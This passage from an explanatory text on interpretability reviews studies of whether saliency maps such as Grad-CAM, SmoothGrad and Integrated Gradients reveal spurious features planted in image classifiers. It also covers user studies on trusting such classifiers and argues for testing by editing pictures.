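Yang and Kim also varied how well the dog predicted a scene. They trained ten scene networks, putting a dog in every bamboo forest picture and in none, some or all of the other nine classes. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in every class, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. The importance Grad-CAM gave the dog followed this pattern closely, while the other saliency methods changed much less. This is the best evidence that a map can respond to how informative a spurious feature is. But the dog covered a large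 part of the picture, and Grad-CAM would blur a small watermark into its surroundings.

Another test altered the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it hardly changed any of the logits, though the dog was still visible. In one example, the logits changed by 0.2 in total, compared with an overall size of 31.9. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still marked the dog's area more strongly than before in over 80% of the pictures. The plain gradient's good result needs caution, because a method that responds weakly to everything will pass this test, and the plain gradient also changed little between the object and scene networks.

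### Known and unknown cues

Adebayo and colleagues, who had earlier tested saliency methods by randomizing a network's weights, later published two studies of spurious features. In the first, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly et al., 2020), they pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto a bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown the backgrounds without animals, the network still labeled 97% of them as the animal paired with that background in training, so it had learned the backgrounds.

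One study used SSIM, the similarity index from the weight-randomization tests, to compare maps from 15 methods, including LRP, with an ideal map that marked only the background. Integrated Gradients scored 0.70, a composite form of LRP 0.69, the ε-rule 0.65 and the plain gradient 0.62. When the ideal map was weighted by each method's own map of the empty background, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The maps marked the background that the network used. But these scores come from a network that relied on the background, so they cannot show whether the methods would have marked it even if the network had ignored it.

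The second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added this comparison. The researchers planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they inserted it into pictures the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many the network reassigned to the cue's class. They called a network spurious if it reassigned more than 85%, and normal if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every cue and class.

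The table shows how closely the maps of tagged pictures matched an ideal map that marks only the tag. The study covered four gradient-based methods and no form of LRP.

| Pictures | Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Spurious | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays | Spurious | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
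| Hand X-rays | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

On the dog photographs, the two kinds of network got almost the same scores, and the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the normal network. This supports Clark and colleagues on an important point, because here the normal network's predictions rarely moved to the tag's class. The X-ray maps separated the networks better, perhaps because there is less to mark on a plain background. The absolute scores are hard to interpret, since SSIM can be high when two maps are blank in the same places.

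All four methods did badly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) planted similar faults in bird photographs, including blur, noise, color shifts and a watermark. According to Adebayo and colleagues, it also found saliency methods ineffective for artifacts people can't easily see. A map can mark the blurred area, but the user sees only a marked lawn and has no reason to suspect blur.

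A user who does not know the cue may inspect only pictures that lack it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the spurious and normal networks' maps of pictures without the cue. On dogs, the maps' similarity was 0.39 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 for Guided Backpropagation. They took this as a sign that the maps would not alert a user to the cue. The scores alone are weak support, since 0.4 is a low similarity by their own guidelines. A better argument is that a user who has only one network's map cannot see how it differs from the other's.

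### What users concluded from the maps

In the 2020 study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. For the normal classifier, the median rating was 4 with the plain gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a classifier that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3 respectively. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the classifier. Participants rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong.

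Half of the 200 participants in the 2022 study were told about possible spurious features. One group saw SmoothGrad maps, and a second saw the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. A third saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user defines with example pictures. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

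| Explanation | Not told, normal | Not told, spurious | Told, normal | Told, spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only participants who used TCAV and knew what to look for rejected the spurious classifier. That is fair if the goal is a clear rejection, but SmoothGrad lowered the classifier's median rating by one point compared with predictions alone, even among people who had received no warning. The maps seem to have made people doubtful without giving them enough evidence to act on. Neither study tested users with LRP maps or let them edit a picture to check a suspicion.

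### What a map can establish and what needs an intervention

A saliency map can identify a part of the picture worth testing. If it marks a watermark, the user learns that the watermark is there and that the method assigns it importance, but not whether the classifier's output depends on it. Inserting the watermark into pictures of other classes tests this more directly than any map, and the proportion of predictions that move to one class is easier to interpret than a color scale.

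Editing a feature shows that the output depends on it, but not why. In the example with the fur and the wall, a dog in ordinary light has features (1, 0) and a score of 1. Painting the wall brighter by 2 changes the features to (1, 2) and the score to −1, so the predicted class becomes "cat". This makes the wall look like a shortcut, although it is a suppressor. Turning up the light instead would brighten both features and give (3, 2), which leaves the score at 1. Editing the wall alone breaks the connection between wall and fur brightness that made the wall useful. For a suppressor, the edit should change everything that the lighting would change.

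Telling a suppressor from a spurious feature requires the labels as well as the classifier. The simplest check is to count how often the feature appears in each class. A watermark predicts the class if it appears on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures, but not if it appears on half of each. Clark and colleagues similarly recommend combining a trained model with statistical tests of individual features against the label. Counting requires no map once the user has a feature in mind, though a map can help suggest one. The counts don't show whether a predictive feature is legitimate, which depends on the task and on whether the connection will hold in new pictures.

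To measure the harm from a shortcut, the user has to change the data. On balanced pictures, the network trained on confounded data had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.89 for the one trained on balanced data, so the shortcut lowered AUROC by 0.10 in that setting. Changing only the test pictures takes much less work than retraining and would have been enough to reveal the drop from 0.92 to 0.79. If nobody knows which feature to balance, testing on photographs from a different source can reveal that something is wrong, and maps of the new errors may then help identify what to edit.
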